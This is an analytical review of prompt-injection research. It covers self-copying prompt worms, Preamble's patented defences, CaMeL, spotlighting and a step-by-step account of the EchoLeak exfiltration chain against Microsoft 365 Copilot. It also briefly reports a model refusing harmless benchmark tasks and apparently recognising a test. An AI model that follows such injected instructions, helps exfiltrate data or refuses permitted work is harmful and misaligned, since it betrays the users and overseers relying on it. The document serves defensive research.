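| How the attack spread | Cases | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt copied itself | 4 | Email assistants (Morris-II), agents in one application (Prompt Infection), coding assistants (AgentHopper), ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) |
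| The agent used its permissions to reach other tools or applications | 4 | Google Assistant, the coding agent Devin, Claude Computer Use, an application that changes database tables |
| One application's output carried the attack into another | 2 | The coding assistant Cursor, Perplexity's Comet browser |
| The agent put a backdoor into a software project | 1 | GitHub Copilot |

Only four of the eleven cases involve a self-copying prompt, and two of those are the laboratory studies by Cohen and colleagues and by Lee and Tiwari. AgentHopper is a demonstration that spread through code repositories. ZombieAgent comes closest to everyday use, because it targeted ChatGPT and combined self-copying with a false entry in the chatbot's memory. The increase from three cases to eight is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples and included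 researchers' demonstrations. Ben Nassi, one of Brodt's co-authors, also co-wrote the Morris-II study.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes a possible worm that is easily mistaken for a demonstrated one. The researchers got Google's Gemini assistant to open a web address containing the subject line of one of the user's emails, which sent that line to an outside server. From this theft on a real product, they inferred, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker could steal the user's contacts in the same way and send them the same prompt.

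### Newer models and real incidents

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris-II attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024 and newer than those in the original studies, and found that it still worked. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the research to worms that cross from one agent platform to another, again in controlled environments. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents, and four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Those figures cover attacks on groups of agents in general, so they do not give a rate for self-copying.

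The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, OpenAI found self-copying injections in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for new prompt injections. OpenAI had given the attacking model the extra goal of making its target repeat the injection where others could read it.

In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole original email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complies, so its reply also contains the hidden instructions. A filter could easily miss them because they don't tell the assistant to ignore earlier instructions, and people often quote emails in their replies.

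This attack worked on GPT-5.4-mini. So did another, in which a fake system warning in a dataset made the model delete a report and copy the attack into a file. A longer attack on the workplace chat service Slack worked on GPT-5.5, leading it through a series of seemingly relevant messages until it forwarded the injected one. OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in training and expects future models to resist them better.

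These tests took place in simulated environments. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS, the company also had no sign of such injections in real security incidents. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, likewise treats Morris-II as proof that a worm is feasible, not as an outbreak on public email systems. His list of real incidents includes worms that spread through software packages, but those are programs, not prompts.

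The same distinction applies to malware that uses a language model as a tool. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that breaks into a computer, copies itself there and uses a locally hosted model to work out how to attack the next one. Its victims need not use AI, and an assistant that ignored every injected instruction would not stop it. The researchers kept the worm inside a closed virtual network.

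Self-copying prompts may have spread unnoticed, since an infected email can look like an ordinary one. Attackers may also have little need for them. Matsuoka points out that an attack can reach many agents through a shared component or a mass message, without passing from one agent to another. The main advantage of a self-copying prompt is that each copy comes from someone the victim knows.

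## Do the defences the paper recommends work?

McHugh and colleagues recommend combining three defences. Preamble's own methods separate trusted text from untrusted text, a system called CaMeL limits what an agent can do, and a technique called spotlighting marks outside text so the model can recognise it. CaMeL has the strongest evidence, but agents that use it complete fewer ordinary tasks. Spotlighting helps somewhat. The paper reports no test of Preamble's methods, so evidence for them has to come from other people's tests of similar designs.

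### Preamble's patented methods

The paper lists three methods from US patent 12,118,471, which Preamble announced in 2024. The patent's 2026 continuation, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input*, describes them at length.

One method is a classifier that looks for commands in the user's text and deletes the forbidden ones before the text reaches the model. In the inventors' example, a user tells the model to ignore its rules against vulgar language and review a bad restaurant. The classifier compares the words with a database of objectionable ones and removes the matches, and the model writes a review without swearing.

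Blocking known bad phrases won't stop a determined attacker. David C advises developers to be wary of this approach because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Screening with a capable language model can work much better. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, chat, banking and travel tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. Without a defence, 54.53% of attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded, but none succeeded when GPT-4.1 also did the screening.

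A poor classifier can do more harm than good. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a GPT-4o agent under attack completed about 61% of its AgentDojo tasks with no defence and only 32% with an injection detector, presumably because the detector also removed material the agent needed. The value of Preamble's classifier depends on its accuracy, but *Prompt Injection 2.0* gives no figure for it.

Another of Preamble's methods tags every token with its source, such as the developer, the user or another bot. Developers then train the model by penalising it heavily whenever it follows an instruction that contains even one untrusted token. The rule is this strict because a user could otherwise reverse the developer's instruction by adding "NOT", or "JK" for "just kidding".

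This would suit a translation service, where only the developer should give instructions, but it suits an assistant less well because users are supposed to tell it what to do. The inventors partly deal with this by letting authenticated users mark their text as trusted. Their list of possible sources includes people, companies and bots, but not the web pages, emails and files that carry indirect prompt injection. A developer could easily add a tag for those, but the inventors seem to have been thinking mainly of direct prompt injection.

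The remaining method gives trusted and untrusted text separate sets of tokens. The word "delete" would have one token when the developer writes it and a different one when a user does, so an attacker could not forge a trusted token by typing. McHugh and colleagues call this a "hard boundary" and compare it to executable-space protection, in which an operating system marks parts of memory as data and the processor does not run anything stored there.

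The comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is. The processor checks the mark every time, whatever the data contains, but a language model has to read the untrusted tokens to translate or summarise them, and only its training discourages it from obeying them.

David C argues similarly about the whole field, saying that detecting injections, training models to resist them and marking outside text all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fix SQL injection, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" it. Preamble itself acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that no permanent fix existed.

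Training can still help a lot. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence very similar to Preamble's tags and separate token sets. A program puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of the input, and the researchers train the model to respond only to the prompt. These models resisted many kinds of handwritten injection, including some that the researchers had adapted to the defence, and remained about as useful as before. They also resisted injections written by automated search better than ordinary models did, though not completely.

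SecAlign, a later method, trains a model to prefer answers to the real instruction over answers to the planted one. According to *PromptArmor*, it performs poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack, because the training makes the model worse at following instructions in general. ASIDE, from 2025, comes closest to separate token sets. It rotates the numerical vectors that represent data tokens, so the model receives the same word in a different form when it is data than when it is an instruction.

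These designs make Preamble's idea plausible, and the patent filings predate all of them. But none uses the patent's exact combination of a penalty for a single untrusted token and two separate dictionaries, so their results don't show whether that combination works.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It accepts that an attacker may fool a model and tries to prevent the fooled model from doing damage. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

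1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. It records that the email came from outside.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The software records that the address came from the email.
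4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks its policy, which allows email only to trusted addresses. If Bob's address isn't among them, the software can ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, the planning model never reads it, and the program has no step for forwarding anything. The instruction could still cause the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, so the last check matters. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023 without tracking where data came from, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could redirect the email this way in that design.

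McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so a planted sentence could still make the second model summarise an email falsely.

CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, the user has to approve so many actions that they may start agreeing without reading. Willison, who is enthusiastic about CaMeL overall, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

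The software can also lose track of where a value came from when the program chooses between two branches based on outside data. Because the planning model writes the whole program before seeing any data, it can't add a step that turns out to be necessary halfway through.

A larger gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one queried a database and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

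The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and planned an extra email to the outside address. The researchers had not set any policies, but one that checked where the address came from might not have helped, since the address arrived in a trusted request.

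Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents send each other instructions and outside data separately. They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With data also sent separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
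| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly everything even with the gap open, but it reduced the share of tasks completed by more than the original seven percentage points. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the reduction averaged 21.6 points, or 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Sending data separately reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to create CaMeL, so the test isn't wholly independent, although its results on task completion are unfavourable to CaMeL.

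CaMeL reduces task completion much more for small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against undefended agents. But without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. Many of the models could not reliably write the program CaMeL needs, and one failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts.

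Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, CapLite, but they ran CaMeL with its creators' code and policies. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It then allows each action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other crucial detail. No attack succeeded against CapLite, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks, barely more than CaMeL. In Willison's example, it would have to stop and ask the user, who never typed Bob's address.

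They also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules about what it may do. Under each defence, attacks got through on at least 11 of the 15 models. Developers who adopt this kind of defence should therefore check carefully which parts still depend on the model's judgement.

### Spotlighting and newer models

Spotlighting takes far less work to implement. The developer marks outside text by putting markers around it, inserting a special symbol between its words, or encoding it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2024 that this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%.

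That result is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the attacks have changed. In the later AgentDojo test in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, spotlighting raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from about 61% to 66%. Repeating the user's request after the outside text raised it to 70%. These figures measure completed tasks, not blocked attacks, so they don't contradict the original result. They suggest that spotlighting does little to hinder the model's tasks, which is a good reason to use it. David C recommends marking data for the same limited purpose of making attacks harder.

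Some newer models resist standard attacks well with no added defence. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Claude's rate may be low partly because it often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, and an agent that refuses a task can't carry out the attack hidden in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Claude recognised the setting as a test of prompt injection.

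The newest models' resistance most likely comes from training aimed specifically at prompt injection, such as OpenAI's training against its own automated attacker. Greater capability doesn't explain the improvement. In two families of open models, Xu and colleagues found that the larger undefended models generally fell for more attacks than the smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low attack success rate, but it completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks and was probably too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

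All these defences look better on fixed benchmarks than they are, because attackers who adapt to them succeed more often. In large-scale tests with adaptive attackers, some attacks succeeded against every frontier model evaluated.

### EchoLeak and the case for layers

McHugh and colleagues argue that the most effective protection combines several layers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files, had three layers when the security company Aim Security found a way to bypass them in January 2025. A classifier looked for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a CSP stopped the page from loading images from unapproved sites.

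Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, got past each one:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person, and the classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents and follows the instructions, putting confidential details into a web address in its answer.
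3. The link filter recognises the usual way of writing a link but misses a variant that gives the address separately at the end of the text.
4. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click.
5. The CSP would block the attacker's site. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the CSP allows and that fetches any address it receives. The request carries the confidential details to the attacker.

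The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The layers of defence made the attack harder, because Aim Security needed a separate trick to get past each one. If any trick had failed, the theft would have failed too, or at least required the employee to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral conclude that Copilot needed better layers.

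Using several layers of defence is reasonable, but layers that look for suspicious text add less protection than one might expect from their number. If three filters each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. But an attacker can study the filters and write an attack that all three miss. Willison argues that even stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough in application security.

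EchoLeak is a fair test of the paper's general advice, but not of the exact combination McHugh and colleagues recommend, because Copilot did not use CaMeL. It isn't obvious that CaMeL would have stopped the attack. The employee asked a question and Copilot answered it, so the attacker didn't need to add a step to the plan. The browser leaked the details when it displayed the answer. CaMeL would have helped only if its developers had treated displaying an outside image as a way of sending data and written a policy for it.

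David C passes on a simple rule: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. This would have helped because a stranger who emails the company has no right to read its internal files, so Copilot could not have combined the stranger's email with those files in one answer. The drawback is that employees often want answers that draw on both. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside email out of some of Copilot's answers, which is a milder version of the same idea.

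The paper's section on defences also omits output encoding, restricted database permissions and user confirmation, each of which helped against the bank, SQL or Zapier attacks. None of these three measures requires the model to recognise an attack, although confirmation requires the user to notice one. McHugh and colleagues later write that people should stay involved in high-stakes decisions, but they give no details.
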